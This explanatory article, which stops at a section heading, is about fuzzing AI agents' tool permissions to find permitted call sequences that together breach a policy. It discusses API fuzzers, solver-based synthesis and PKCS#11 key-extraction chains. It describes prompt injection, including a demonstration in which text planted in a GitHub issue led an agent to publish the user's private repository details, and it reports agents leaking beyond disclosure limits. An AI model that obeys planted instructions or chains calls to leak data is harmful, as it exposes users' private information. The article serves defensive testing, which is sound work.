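# Fuzzing AI agents' tool permissions: searching for permitted call sequences that together break a policy

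## How can permitted tool calls add up to a forbidden effect?

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, which are functions that read files, change records, send messages or run code. Whoever deploys the agent decides which tools it may use and usually attaches a rule to each one. Fuzzing the agent's tool permissions means generating many sequences of calls that those rules allow and checking whether any sequence produces an effect the deployer meant to forbid. Software testers have used fuzzing since the early 1990s to find inputs that make programs fail. It has a new use in agents because their permissions usually apply to one call at a time, while several calls together can cause harm.

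### The agent loop and its checks

A large language model (LLM) agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) puts it in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. On each pass, the model reads the user's request and everything that has happened since, picks a tool and fills in its arguments. The surrounding software executes the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then chooses another call or stops. A trace is the ordered record of calls, arguments and results from one run.

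Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) stress in *ChainFuzzer* that an agent's model chooses tools and arguments while it runs, so two similar requests can produce different traces. In their example, a user asks for a patch to fix a bug, and the agent searches the web, downloads a result, writes it to a file and executes the file. Each step makes sense for the task, but together they run whatever code a stranger has put online.

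Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets one agent use tools from many suppliers. In July 2026, the project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the rules for tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that specifies its arguments. The agent's software requests the list of tools from a server, the model chooses among them, and the software sends the server a call with the tool's name and arguments. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call.

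The same specification has no session that links one call to the next. If a server needs to remember something, such as the contents of a shopping basket, it returns an identifier that the model must pass back in later calls. The link between calls therefore depends on text the model writes. When a server checks a call, it can use only that request and any records it has kept.

A per-call check is a rule that allows or refuses a single tool call without regard to the rest of the sequence. It may be a list of permitted tools, a spending limit, a list of approved recipients, or a person clicking "approve". A policy forbids certain effects, whatever sequence of calls produces them. A breaching chain is a sequence that breaks the policy even though every call in it passes its per-call check.

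### A salary figure gets out

Take a company whose agent has four tools.

| Tool | Needs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| read_salaries | nothing | returns the salary list as text |
| summarise | text | returns shorter text with the figures intact |
| save_page | text | puts the text on an internal page |
| share_link | a page | makes that page readable outside the company |

The company permits all four, but its policy forbids making any salary figure readable outside the company. The agent calls read_salaries and gets the list. It calls save_page with that list, and the tool returns an identifier, say page_17. It then calls share_link with page_17. Anyone with the link can now read the salaries, so three permitted calls have together broken the policy.

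It is tempting to blame share_link, since nothing was visible outside until that call. But suppose page_17 had held the canteen menu. The agent would have sent exactly the same request, character for character, and the company would have been glad of it. A check that works only from the call and its arguments must give the same answer both times. If it allows the call, the salaries get out, and if it refuses, nobody can publish the menu. The other two calls are no better as culprits, because payroll staff need to read salaries and may well need them on an internal page. (Where nobody ever publishes anything, taking share_link away is a perfectly good fix. The difficulty arises when people need every tool.)

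A sequence that passes the list through summarise before it reaches the page still breaks the policy. The wording changes, but the figures stay the same, and the policy covers the figures.

An experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) suggests that having a person approve each call does not solve this problem. In the paper's leading example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool and recipient are both permitted, and the file name is unremarkable. Among 80 volunteers who played the reviewer, the 20 who saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the next action approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55%). Another 20 saw the user's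 original restriction and a full log of earlier events, and they still approved 39 of 120. Some of the unsafe requests could be recognized without the history, for instance because the recipient was prohibited, so missing history does not fully explain the 55%.

### Searching for the chain

With four tools, anyone can find the breaching chain by looking at the table, but a hundred tools allow a million ordered sequences of three calls, even before counting different arguments. Fuzzing is a way to search them. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018), a survey, traces the word to 1990, when Miller and colleagues used "fuzz" for a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs. It defines fuzz testing as the use of fuzzing to test whether a program violates a security policy. The oracle is the procedure that decides whether a given execution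 violated the policy.

Early fuzzers tested the policy that a program must not crash, so their oracle had to do almost nothing beyond detecting crashes. In the salary leak, all three calls return success, so someone has to state the policy in a form that a test can apply to a trace. Even a whole trace is sometimes not enough. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes breaches that show only when one compares two runs. The effort looks worthwhile, because 302 of the 365 flaws that Wu and colleagues confirmed in real agent applications needed more than one tool.

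### Four ways in which compliance fails to add up

An oracle must track different things depending on how the breach happens. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four mechanisms. It covers business workflows, mostly in insurance underwriting, where a step may be a whole software component rather than one tool call. It defines a violation as an execution in which every step satisfies the policy for that step but the complete execution violates the policy for the workflow, which has the same structure as a breaching chain of tool calls. None of the paper's cases needs an attacker.

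The simplest case is a cumulative sum violation. Suppose a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 on an item without approval, and the company's daily limit is $250. If the agent makes three $90 purchases in one day, each passes the per-item check, but together they come to $270. No component catches this because none keeps a running total. The same problem can arise with quantities of different kinds. In a loan application, the stated income, the amount requested and the debt-to-income ratio can each be within their own limits while the combined risk score, which no component computes, is above the threshold for human review.

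In threshold laundering, the right check exists but runs too early. For example, an insurer refers any account with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years to a manager. The first document shows $210,000, so the account passes and goes on to an automatic quote. A second document then adds a closed claim of $75,000, which brings the total to $285,000, but the check is not repeated. Running the check last would fix this, and the paper accepts that this works for a single quantity but argues that it fails when several quantities settle at different steps. That seems slightly too strong, because a check just before the quote goes out could cover them all if it had access to the whole account. However, it would no longer be a per-call check, which is the paper's point.

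In authority creep, permitted steps together keep a decision from the person who should make it. Suppose an insurer requires any account with three or more material exceptions to its guidelines to go to a higher authority, and the intake software flags four. A component that cleans up addresses treats two conflicting locations as one property, which leaves three exceptions. Another matches an unexplained loss to a claim already on file, leaving two. A third marks a discrepancy in floor area as immaterial because it is within a five percent tolerance. The router receives a count of one, applies its rule correctly and doesn't escalate the account. Any one of these removals alone would have left three exceptions and sent the account to the higher authority. The count drops below three at whichever component runs second.

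Kurady and colleagues apply the label only to judgement calls, not to plain corrections such as deleting a record that a retry had duplicated. Their own example fits this restriction poorly. If the two locations really are one property and the loss really is a duplicate, the account never had more than two genuine exceptions and the router was right. The mechanism depends on removals that a reasonable person could have decided against. An oracle for it therefore has to make those judgements again from the raw evidence, which is much harder than adding up purchases.

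Context collapse happens when a decision rests on a summary of a summary. An insurance application contains five important facts, including pending litigation and a large earlier loss under investigation. Each stage condenses the file from the stage before. One stage keeps the $180,000 figure for the loss but drops the words "under investigation". The underwriter receives a packet with only one of the five facts, reads it carefully and approves an account that the original application would have sent for referral. Each summary was faithful to its input, and reviewers could compare it only with that input. A more sceptical underwriter would not have helped, because the packet did not contain the missing facts.

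These examples are constructed, and the paper reports no measurements, so it shows that such failures can happen but not how often. The salary leak does not fit neatly into any of the four categories, because nothing adds up to a total, no check comes too early, and the figures reach the outside page undiluted. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a category that fits, called permission laundering, in which a restricted value passes through several allowed calls, may change form on the way, and arrives somewhere it should not. In the paper's opening example, which resembles the salary leak, an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list.

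### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), the best-known warning about tool combinations, concerns leaks of this kind, but caused by an attacker. It names three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally.

A language model receives the user's instructions and the content of a web page or an email as one sequence of text, and it cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. An outsider can therefore plant text that steers the agent's next calls, an attack Willison named prompt injection. If the agent can also read private data and send data out, the planted text can make it send the private data to the outsider. Even a tool that loads an image from a web address, or that offers the user a link to click, can send data out. Willison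 also points out that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources, and no supplier can protect a user against a combination that the user put together.

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated all of this with a single, widely used set of tools (*GitHub MCP Exploited*, 2025). GitHub hosts public and private code repositories, and anyone may file an issue, a kind of bug report, against a public one. The company planted instructions in such an issue. The user then made a harmless request for the agent, running on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the public repository's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, then read the user's private repositories and published what it had found in a pull request, a proposed change to the code, which anyone could read. The published details included the names of private projects, a plan to move abroad and the user's salary.

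The user had asked for the issues and had given the agent access to the private repositories, and opening pull requests is routine for a coding agent. Invariant Labs stress that the tools were trustworthy and the server's code had no flaw, so GitHub could not have fixed the problem by patching the server. The desktop program asked the user to confirm each call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Invariant Labs, which sells scanners for this kind of attack, demonstrated it on repositories set up for the purpose. The demonstration proves that the attack was possible, but not that any criminal had used it.

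Meta has turned Willison's warning into a design rule, the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. The third property is broader than Willison's version because it includes damaging actions that send nothing out, such as deleting a database.

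The four-tool agent obeys this rule. It has private data and a way to send that data out, but it reads no outside text, unless a stranger can write into something like a comment field in the salary records. The agent can still break its policy. Willison and Meta set out to stop prompt injection, so this is no objection to them, but a deployer who has ruled out the three-part combination has ruled out only one cause of chains that breach the policy and should check for others.

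### An attacker, a careless request, an ordinary task

The wording of a request can lead an agent to a forbidden effect even without an attacker. Suppose someone asks the agent to publish a page telling job applicants everything they need to know about pay at the company. The requester means the pay bands but doesn't say so, and the agent publishes the salary list. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study failures that start from harmless instructions, and they explicitly include sequences of benign-looking steps with an unsafe result. In one case, a user gives a slightly ambiguous instruction to set up an account with limited privileges for remote login, and the agent turns on password login for the entire system, which weakens the protection of every account. The researchers deliberately varied the wording until something went wrong, so the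 case is little evidence of how often ordinary users cause such failures by accident.

Sometimes a forbidden effect occurs even though no single instruction is careless. A manager asks the agent to put the annual pay review on the team's internal page, and later in the same session asks it to share that page with a contractor who needs the project schedule. Both requests are clear and the agent carries out both correctly, but the contractor can now see the pay review. This is close to carelessness, since the manager might have remembered what was on the page, but the remedy is different. Better instructions would have prevented the problem with the job-applicant page, whereas here a person or system has to keep track of what the page contains.

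Whether an agent makes such a sequence of calls depends on the model. Pandey and colleagues gave two agents a calendar task with a limit on how much they could disclose in total. Checks on individual calls could not detect a breach of this limit by either agent. The agent running on Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, with every call authorised, and the one running on Gemma-4 never did.

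All three causes can produce the same trace: read_salaries, save_page, share_link. A test of the permissions can therefore look for that trace directly, without inventing an attacker or a clumsy user. But finding out how likely a particular agent is to produce it requires running the model.

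## How do API-sequence fuzzers decide which calls to try?

Testers of web services faced this search problem years before people were building agents. A program usually reaches a web service through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that the service accepts. In the common REST style, most requests create, read, update or delete an object such as a project or a blog post, and the service answers with a status code. A code in the 200s means success, one in the 400s means the service refused the request, and a 500 means the service itself failed. Many requests depend on earlier ones. For instance, deleting a blog post requires the identifier that the service assigned when it created the post.

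A fuzzer that ignores which calls depend on earlier ones wastes most of its time. The four-tool agent has 340 possible sequences of one to four calls (4 + 16 + 64 + 256). Three quarters of them fail at the first call, because read_salaries is the only tool that can run without an earlier call.

### Growing sequences out of ones that worked

Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk (2018), in *REST-ler*, described a fuzzer that works out these needs automatically. The tool, now usually spelled RESTler, starts from the service's specification, a machine-readable file that lists every request, its parameters and the fields of its response. The usual format is OpenAPI, formerly called Swagger. From this file, RESTler infers which requests produce an object and which consume one. For example, if creating a post returns an id and deleting a post requires an id, then deletion depends on creation.

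RESTler starts with an empty sequence and builds longer ones by adding one request per round. In each round, it extends every sequence it has kept with each request whose required objects are produced by earlier requests in that sequence. It then fills in the remaining parameters and runs the result. Identifiers come from the live responses, and all other values come from a small dictionary that the user supplies. In the experiments, the dictionary held two values for each type, such as "sampleString" and an empty string for text. RESTler tests each combination of values separately. If the last request succeeds, it keeps the sequence for the next round; otherwise it drops the sequence and logs the error. The search continues up to a sequence length the user sets.

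To test whether RESTler needed both dependencies and the dropping of refused sequences, Atlidakis and colleagues wrote a small blog service with a planted fault. The fault occurred only when an update request carried the correct checksum of the post's current text, which a fuzzer has to read from one response and pass back in a later request. Without dependencies, RESTler never triggered it. With dependencies but no dropping, it needed more than 4,600 tests and 1,750 seconds to try all sequences of up to three requests. With both, it found the fault and covered the same code in fewer than 800 tests and 179 seconds. This nearly sixfold saving in tests is more informative than the failure without dependencies, which was largely predictable because the fault was designed to need a dependency.

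### Counting the salary agent's sequences

The same rule shrinks the search for the four-tool agent a good deal.

| Calls in sequence | Any order | Dependencies met | Of these, breaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 64 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 256 | 36 | 9 |
| Total | 340 | 50 | 10 |

The first call must be read_salaries. It produces text, so the next call can be read_salaries, summarise or save_page, which gives three sequences of two calls. All four tools can follow the sequence ending in save_page, because it has produced a page. Only three can follow each of the other two, so there are 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 sequences of three calls. Six of those include a page and four do not, so there are 6 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 36 sequences of four calls.

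All the text in this example comes from the salary list, so every page contains salaries, summarised or not, and every sequence that includes share_link breaks the policy. There are ten such sequences of three or four calls. The only one with three calls is read, save, share. The other nine have four calls. Four of these add another call to the end of read, save, share, so they only repeat its breach. The remaining five add share_link to the end of each of the other three-call sequences that have a page.

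The table counts the orders in which tools can be called and ignores the choice of arguments. A sequence that creates two pages could then share either one, but RESTler would not try both, because it uses objects strictly in the order they appeared. This makes no difference in the salary example. But if the first page held the canteen menu and the second held the salaries, a single call to share_link would publish the menu and the test would miss the leak.

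The rule also does not stop the number of sequences from growing exponentially. Once a page exists, every tool is available, and each further call multiplies the possibilities by four, as it did without the rule. For sequences of n calls the count is (4ⁿ⁻¹ + 2ⁿ⁻¹)/2, which approaches one eighth of the unrestricted 4ⁿ. That reduction is worthwhile, but allowing one more call brings the count to about half of 4ⁿ, and allowing two more brings it to about twice 4ⁿ.

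### Breadth-first, fast and random searches

The procedure so far is a breadth-first search: it runs all sequences of one length before trying longer ones. On GitLab, a large code-hosting service, Atlidakis and colleagues tested four request types for handling commits (saved changes to code). With about 17 combinations of values for each request, more than 21 million sequences of up to four requests were possible. When its five hours ran out, RESTler had kept 2,153 valid sequences of length four. To reach longer sequences, the researchers tried two searches that need less computation.

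The fast breadth-first search adds each request to only one of the sequences that could take it. If it adds each tool to the first sequence that fits, the salary agent produces 1, 3, 4 and 4 sequences at lengths one to four. That makes 12 sequences instead of 50, and two of the 12 break the policy. The random walk builds a single sequence by adding one randomly chosen request at a time, and starts over with an empty sequence when it can't extend it any further. A four-call walk through the salary tools would break the policy about one time in five.

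Five hours of each search on five groups of GitLab requests gave the following results. The line counts exclude code that runs when GitLab starts.

| Request group | Breadth-first | Fast breadth-first | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 4 calls, 1,486 lines | 17 calls, 1,482 lines | 14 calls, 1,442 lines |
| Branches | 6 calls, 1,026 lines | 42 calls, 974 lines | 24 calls, 988 lines |
| Issues | 3 calls, 1,158 lines | 5 calls, 1,150 lines | 15 calls, 1,122 lines |
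| Repositories | 5 calls, 1,030 lines | 23 calls, 986 lines | 14 calls, 940 lines |
| User groups | 3 calls, 798 lines | 21 calls, 772 lines | 31 calls, 786 lines |

The plain breadth-first search reached the most code in every group, even though its sequences were by far the shortest. All three searches found the same four distinct server errors. RESTler uses the fast search by default because the number of sequences it carries forward stays small (31 for user groups, compared with 13,421).

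That choice makes sense for finding crashes but looks less suitable for finding breaches. The 12 sequences that the fast search tries on the salary agent do not include the one that reads the list, summarises it, saves the summary and shares the page. This hardly matters for finding a crash in share_link, since any sequence that produces a page will do. But whether sharing a page breaks a policy on salary figures depends on what the page contains, and so on the calls that produced it. If the company started refusing to save unaltered salary lists, the sequence that summarises the list first would still leak, and the fast search could miss it.

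RESTler later gained a mode that limits request values rather than sequences. Corradini, Zampieri and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Comparison of Black-box Test Case Generation Tools for RESTful APIs*, describe it as generating every sequence while allowing each request at most two sets of values, one valid and one invalid. This trade-off seems better for testing permissions, at least when there are few enough tools to try every order.

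### Types in libraries, names on the web

Atlidakis and colleagues took part of their method from Randoop, a 2007 tool by Pacheco and colleagues that tests object-oriented libraries. Randoop keeps a pool of call sequences that have run normally and builds new sequences from them. It picks a method at random, finds sequences in the pool that produce values of the types the method needs, joins them, appends the call and runs the result. If the run breaks a general rule of the language, such as that an object must equal itself, Randoop reports a failing test. If the sequence runs normally and produces something new, Randoop adds it to the pool. It discards sequences that only rebuild an object equal to one it already has, and those that end in an ordinary exception.

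A library declares its types, so Randoop can tell when a method needs a file. Web APIs offer much weaker clues. Lin, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *foREST* that a web response contains many named fields and that developers choose the names freely. They may use one name for different things or different names for the same thing. In GitLab, for example, the "path" value in one response can serve as the "id" in the next request. A fuzzer has to guess such links from the names.

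Fuzzers often guess wrong about which calls depend on each other. Kim, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Test Generation for REST APIs*, ran ten tools on 20 open-source services and found that none covered much code. The best tool without access to the source code reached 45% of lines in an hour. They blamed poor parameter values, specifications that did not match the service, and dependency inference, where simple name matching produced many false links and missed many real ones. On LanguageTool, a grammar checker, most of the tools failed even in 24 hours to detect that the text-checking request needs a language code from the request that lists languages. Kim and colleagues do not say what share of inferred links was wrong, but they report that almost 99% of more than 1,000 public specifications contained some mismatch with the service, so the specifications that fuzzers rely on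 to infer links are often inaccurate too.

Lin and colleagues describe subtler errors, in which the names match but the link doesn't help. A request that lists projects looks like a source of project identifiers, but it returns nothing until someone has created a project. A request that creates a project takes a name, and the list of existing projects can supply one, but the service will reject a name already in use. Lin and colleagues instead inferred dependencies from the web addresses. If the address for branches sits under a project's address, the fuzzer should create the project first. On GitLab and WordPress, this approach covered between 11.5% and 82.5% more code than the next best tool and found 11 new bugs.

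A missed link does much more damage than a false one. If the fuzzer wrongly treats share_link as accepting any text, it will try share_link in seven sequences that have no page. The service will refuse those seven calls, but the fuzzer will still find all ten breaches. If the fuzzer instead misses that share_link needs the identifier returned by save_page, it will use the dictionary value "sampleString", which share_link will refuse every time. The other 40 sequences will run without errors, but the fuzzer will report no breach. A tester looking for breaches should therefore keep doubtful links and let the service refuse any invalid calls.

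### Better values and longer sequences

Later tools kept RESTler's basic loop and addressed its weaknesses, including its tiny dictionary. *Pythia* (Atlidakis, Geambasu and colleagues, 2020) uses sequences from RESTler as seeds and trains a small neural network to compress and reproduce them. Adding a little random noise to the compressed form yields a slightly different sequence that usually still obeys the API's grammar. Pythia uses the differences between this sequence and the original to select which values to change and what to replace them with, then corrupts a few bytes. It also tracks which parts of the service's code each test runs, and selects the tests that reach new paths for further changes. This technique, called coverage feedback, requires access to the service's code.

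Pythia found 29 new bugs in GitLab, the social network Mastodon and the shopping platform Spree, where RESTler had found two. A typical bug was triggered by requests to create a project, create a branch, and then commit a file whose path contained an invalid character. But Pythia changes only the contents of requests and never tries a new order of calls. When it started from only 12 hours of RESTler's output on GitLab's issues, RESTler kept running and eventually overtook it by moving on to longer sequences. If its seed stops at save_page, Pythia could put any amount of strange text on the salary agent's page but would never add the call that shares it.

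Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *MINER*, tried to generate longer sequences. They found that in a 12-hour run on GitLab's project requests, about 85% of the sequences RESTler sent had only one or two requests. The 42-call sequences in the table above are much longer because the table gives the longest sequence in each run, not the typical one, and because project requests have far more parameters to get wrong. Short sequences miss many errors. Of 56 published GitLab errors that Lyu and colleagues examined, 77% needed more than one request.

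MINER therefore keeps every sequence whose requests have all succeeded and uses these as templates for new ones, favouring longer templates. It weights a template of length l by log₁₀(l + 1), so a template of nine requests is about three times as likely to be chosen as a template of one. A neural network trained during the run learns which parameter values tend to succeed together. In 48-hour runs on each of 11 APIs from GitLab, Bugzilla and WordPress, 91% of MINER's requests got past the service's checks, compared with 74% of RESTler's, and MINER found an average of 15.3 distinct errors, compared with RESTler's 7.7. Some of that gain came from an extra test that adds parameters the request does not define. The vendors had confirmed seven of the errors as logic bugs by the time the paper appeared.

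MINER uses its learned values for every request except the last, where it picks values at random from the dictionary in the hope of provoking abnormal behavior. The bugs RESTler found in GitLab mostly follow the same pattern, in which several ordinary requests put the service into a state where one odd request triggers the bug. Using ordinary requests to build up state is worth copying when testing an agent's permissions, but ending with an odd request will mostly miss policy breaches, because a breaching chain contains only ordinary requests.

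### Which fuzzers work best now?

*Web Fuzzing Commons, Dataset, Guidelines and Evaluations* (Sahin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent evaluation, and the researchers have since added results from late 2026. In 2025 they ran six fuzzers on 36 APIs, ten times each, for an hour per run. On average, EvoMaster got at least one successful response from 47% of an API's addresses, RESTler from 24%, and LLamaRestTest, which uses language models, from 13%. LLamaRestTest's developers had earlier reported that it outperformed RESTler.

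LLamaRestTest got no successful response from 27 of the 36 APIs, but it beat every other tool on one of the remaining nine. Sahin and colleagues sampled the logs and found that some tools crashed on specifications with small errors, while others left out a prefix that every address needed. The results therefore don't show that language models are bad at choosing calls. EvoMaster's developers ran these experiments, and they had long since fixed any crashes their own tool had on the same APIs.

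The late-2026 round shows how much such preparation can matter. The developers of CATS, EvoMaster, Schemathesis and WuppieFuzz all took part, supplied login details to every tool and fixed obvious faults after trial runs. RESTler and LLamaRestTest were not included. CATS came first, Schemathesis second and EvoMaster third on 56 APIs, with ten minutes per run. Too much changed between the rounds to say why the ranking changed, but a ranking that moves this much is a poor basis for choosing a search method.

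Stennett, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRestTest at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition*, report that their fuzzer, which uses a language model, came first of six in a competition on 11 APIs. It found an average of 67 distinct server errors per API, against 25 for the runner-up. The fuzzer infers dependencies from parameter names with similar meanings, whereas RESTler matches the names more literally, and it revises those dependencies as it runs. A reinforcement-learning component, rewarded for successes and server errors, picks the next request. The language model suggests parameter values before the main run starts. Using a cheap model, this cost $1.83 for all the competition runs combined.

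The error counts may be inflated. According to Sahin and colleagues, a fuzzer could accumulate "unique" faults on some of the competition's APIs by repeating the same request. They develop several of the tools that lost, so they have an interest in the matter, but their objection is specific and easy to check. Repetition could not inflate another of AutoRestTest's results: it successfully used about 17 of the 29 operations in an average API, more than any rival. AutoRestTest leaves the order of calls to the reinforcement learner, so these results don't show that a language model is good at choosing that order. A model that suggests realistic values may still help a great deal, because a call that the service refuses cannot set up later calls.

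### What these tools assume

All of these fuzzers send the API calls themselves. RESTler, for example, sends exactly the sequence of requests it has chosen and can repeat it later. Its developers could easily reproduce nearly all of the bugs they found in GitLab. The exceptions appeared only when two requests arrived at almost the same moment. With an agent, the model chooses the calls, so a tester cannot count on getting the same sequence twice.

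The fuzzers also rely on objects with recognisable kinds. They can build the 50 sequences from a specification that lists what each call needs, such as a page for share_link. But the specification doesn't describe what a text contains, so counting the ten breaches also required knowing what read_salaries returns and what summarise leaves in.

The state that one test leaves behind can spoil the next test unless testers reset the service. Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk restarted GitLab between experiments, and Corradini and colleagues reset every service's database before each session. When Sahin and colleagues replayed about 54,600 tests that EvoMaster had generated, a fifth of them failed. Some failed only because timestamps had changed, but others tried to delete an object that an earlier test had already deleted. Testers can restore a database from a copy, but a sent email is harder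 to undo.

Finally, a fuzzer needs an oracle, a way to recognize a failure. RESTler's original oracle was the status code 500, which its developers acknowledged could not reveal an information leak. That version would count the salary leak as a success and keep the sequence to build longer ones from it. Later versions also check some security rules, such as the rule that nobody can read a deleted object.

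## Can a breaching sequence be built from contracts instead of found by trial?

API fuzzers learn which sequences work by sending them. If a tester has a contract for each call, stating exactly what it needs and does, a program can deduce a harmful sequence and run only that one. This avoids thousands of failed attempts on live tools, which matters when a tool sends emails. The hard part is then writing the contracts, which may be wrong.

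### Contracts and blame

A contract states what must be true before a call (its preconditions) and what will be true after it (its postconditions). Alpuente, Pardo and Villanueva (2016), in *Symbolic Abstract Contract Synthesis in a Rewriting Framework*, describe a function that inserts a number into a set. If the set exists, has room and does not yet contain the number, then after the call it contains the number and the function returns 1. Their software infers such contracts from C code, then tries to refute the doubtful ones by looking for a call that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition.

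Contracts also determine who is at fault. The caller is at fault if a precondition does not hold, and the function's supplier is at fault if the preconditions hold but a postcondition fails. CrossHair, a testing tool for Python, automatically reports a failed precondition as the caller's error. *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution* (Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one function accepts only numbers of zero or more, and a second subtracts ten from its input and passes the result to the first. When the input is 3, the second function calls the first with −7, and CrossHair reports the error against the second function.

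Each of the salary agent's tools already has a simple contract, made up of a precondition (what the tool needs) and a postcondition (its effect). For share_link, the precondition is that a page exists, and the postcondition is that people outside the company can read it.

When the agent calls read_salaries, save_page and share_link, all the preconditions and postconditions hold. The calls make the salaries public, yet under the rule of blame, neither the caller, who must meet the preconditions, nor any supplier, who must meet the postconditions, is at fault.

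### Putting the policy into the search

Contract-violation synthesis means constructing a sequence of calls that makes a stated condition fail. For the salary agent, the result depends on which condition the tester states. A search for a broken postcondition will find no sequence of any length, because the tools work correctly. A search for a broken precondition will return sequences such as share_link on its own, which the tool refuses. The tester has to add the policy as a separate condition, because it depends on where the text on the page came from. That information comes from earlier calls, and share_link's contract can't express it.

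The search therefore needs an extra state variable, a mark that is on when text contains salary figures. The read_salaries tool returns marked text, summarise leaves the mark unchanged, and save_page copies it from the text to the page. A program can then check the policy by testing that no page is both marked and readable outside.

Recording only whether read_salaries has run would be simpler, but it would produce false reports of a breach. Suppose the agent has a fifth tool, read_menu, which returns the canteen menu. The agent reads the salaries, reads the menu, saves the menu and shares the page. The simpler variable would indicate a breach even though the agent shared only the menu. The page's mark would be off, so it would correctly indicate no breach.

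### Asking a solver

A solver is a program that takes a set of logical formulas and looks for values that make all of them true. For small yes-or-no problems like this one, it can also prove that no such values exist. The tester first fixes the length of the sequence, say three calls. Each state variable then gets one copy for the starting state and one for the state after each call, so page₂ means "a page exists after two calls". To keep the example small, the variables track only the latest text and the latest page. The formulas are as follows.

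- At the start, every variable is off.
- If call i is read_salaries, textᵢ and text_markᵢ are on. If it is read_menu, textᵢ is on and text_markᵢ is off.
- If call i is summarise, textᵢ₋₁ must be on, and nothing else changes.
- If call i is save_page, textᵢ₋₁ must be on. Afterwards pageᵢ is on, publicᵢ is off, and page_markᵢ equals text_markᵢ₋₁.
- If call i is share_link, pageᵢ₋₁ must be on. Afterwards publicᵢ is on.
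- Any variable that a call does not set keeps its value.
- After the last call, public and page_mark are both on.

The final formula is the negation of the policy, so any solution is a breaching sequence if the formulas describe the tools correctly.

There is no solution of length two. The sequence has to switch public on, and only share_link does that. It cannot come first, because there is no page to share. If it comes second, save_page must come first, but then there is no text to save. With a length of three, the same reasoning puts share_link last and save_page second. Either reading tool could come first and supply the text, but only read_salaries also supplies the mark. The only solution is therefore read_salaries, save_page, share_link. To confirm this, the tester adds a formula that rules out this sequence and runs the solver again.

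The method becomes more useful when the rules change. Suppose, as before, that the company makes save_page refuse an unaltered salary list. This adds one precondition and one variable, which records whether the text has been through summarise. The solver now finds no breaching sequence of three calls and exactly one of four: read_salaries, summarise, save_page, share_link.

### Extracting keys from security devices

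The most thoroughly studied breaching chains come from cryptographic hardware. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant machine that stores keys and does the encryption itself, so the keys never have to leave it. Smartcards and USB tokens do the same on a small scale. The most popular API for these devices is PKCS#11, first published in 1995. A program refers to each key by a handle, which reveals nothing about the key's value. Each key has attributes that control how it can be used, and a key with the attribute "sensitive" must never appear outside the device unencrypted.

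Keys sometimes have to move between devices, so the API includes a wrap call, which encrypts one key under another and returns the result. It also includes a decrypt call for ordinary data. Focardi and Luccio (2021), in *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud*, recount how Clulow showed that these two calls are enough to extract a sensitive key. The attacker wraps the target key under a second key, then has the device decrypt the result with the second key, which returns the target key in plain form. Both calls are permitted as long as the target is extractable and the second key has the attributes for wrapping and decrypting. As with share_link, the problem is that nothing in the decrypt request distinguishes a wrapped key from other encrypted data.

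The standard's usage guide nevertheless stated that "a key that is sensitive will always remain sensitive". Focardi and Luccio point out that this is true of the attribute, but an attacker wants the key itself, which can leak while still marked sensitive.

*Formal Analysis of PKCS#11* (Delaune, Kremer and Steel, 2008) expressed the problem as rules for a model checker, a program that explores the states a set of rules can reach. Each API call became a rule that specifies what the attacker must already have, which attributes must be on or off, what the attacker gains, and which attributes change. For wrapping, the attacker needs handles to two keys, one with the "wrap" attribute and the other with "extract", and gains the second key encrypted under the first. Everything the attacker gains stays in a growing collection, which, like the salary mark, carries the effects of earlier calls forward.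 To test the policy, the model checker searches for a reachable state in which the attacker has both a handle to a sensitive key and that key's value. Clulow's attack reaches such a state in two steps. The researchers had to limit the number of new keys and random values because the problem is undecidable without a limit.

Forbidding any key from having both the wrap and decrypt attributes is the obvious patch, and it blocks the two-call chain but leaves others open. *Secure your PKCS#11 token against API attacks!*, by Bortolozzo, Marchetto and colleagues, describes one that Delaune and colleagues found by model checking. The attacker makes up a key and has the device encrypt it under a stored key that can both encrypt and unwrap. The attacker then unwraps the result with that stored key, and the device stores the made-up key as an ordinary key. After switching on its wrap attribute, the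 attacker wraps the sensitive key under it and decrypts the result outside the device, where the patch has no effect. Even if that chain is blocked, an attacker can import the same key twice and give each copy one of the two conflicting attributes. Someone who has just blocked the two-call chain could easily overlook these attacks, so it makes sense to rerun the search after every patch.

The search can also create the objects it needs. *Adaptive Exploit Generation against Security Devices and Security APIs* (2024) describes a system that generates attacks from a formal model, and tests that system on five PKCS#11 configurations. In one configuration, the attack generated a new key that could both wrap and decrypt, instead of using the second key already on the device, and then proceeded as Clulow had.

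### What Tookan found on real devices

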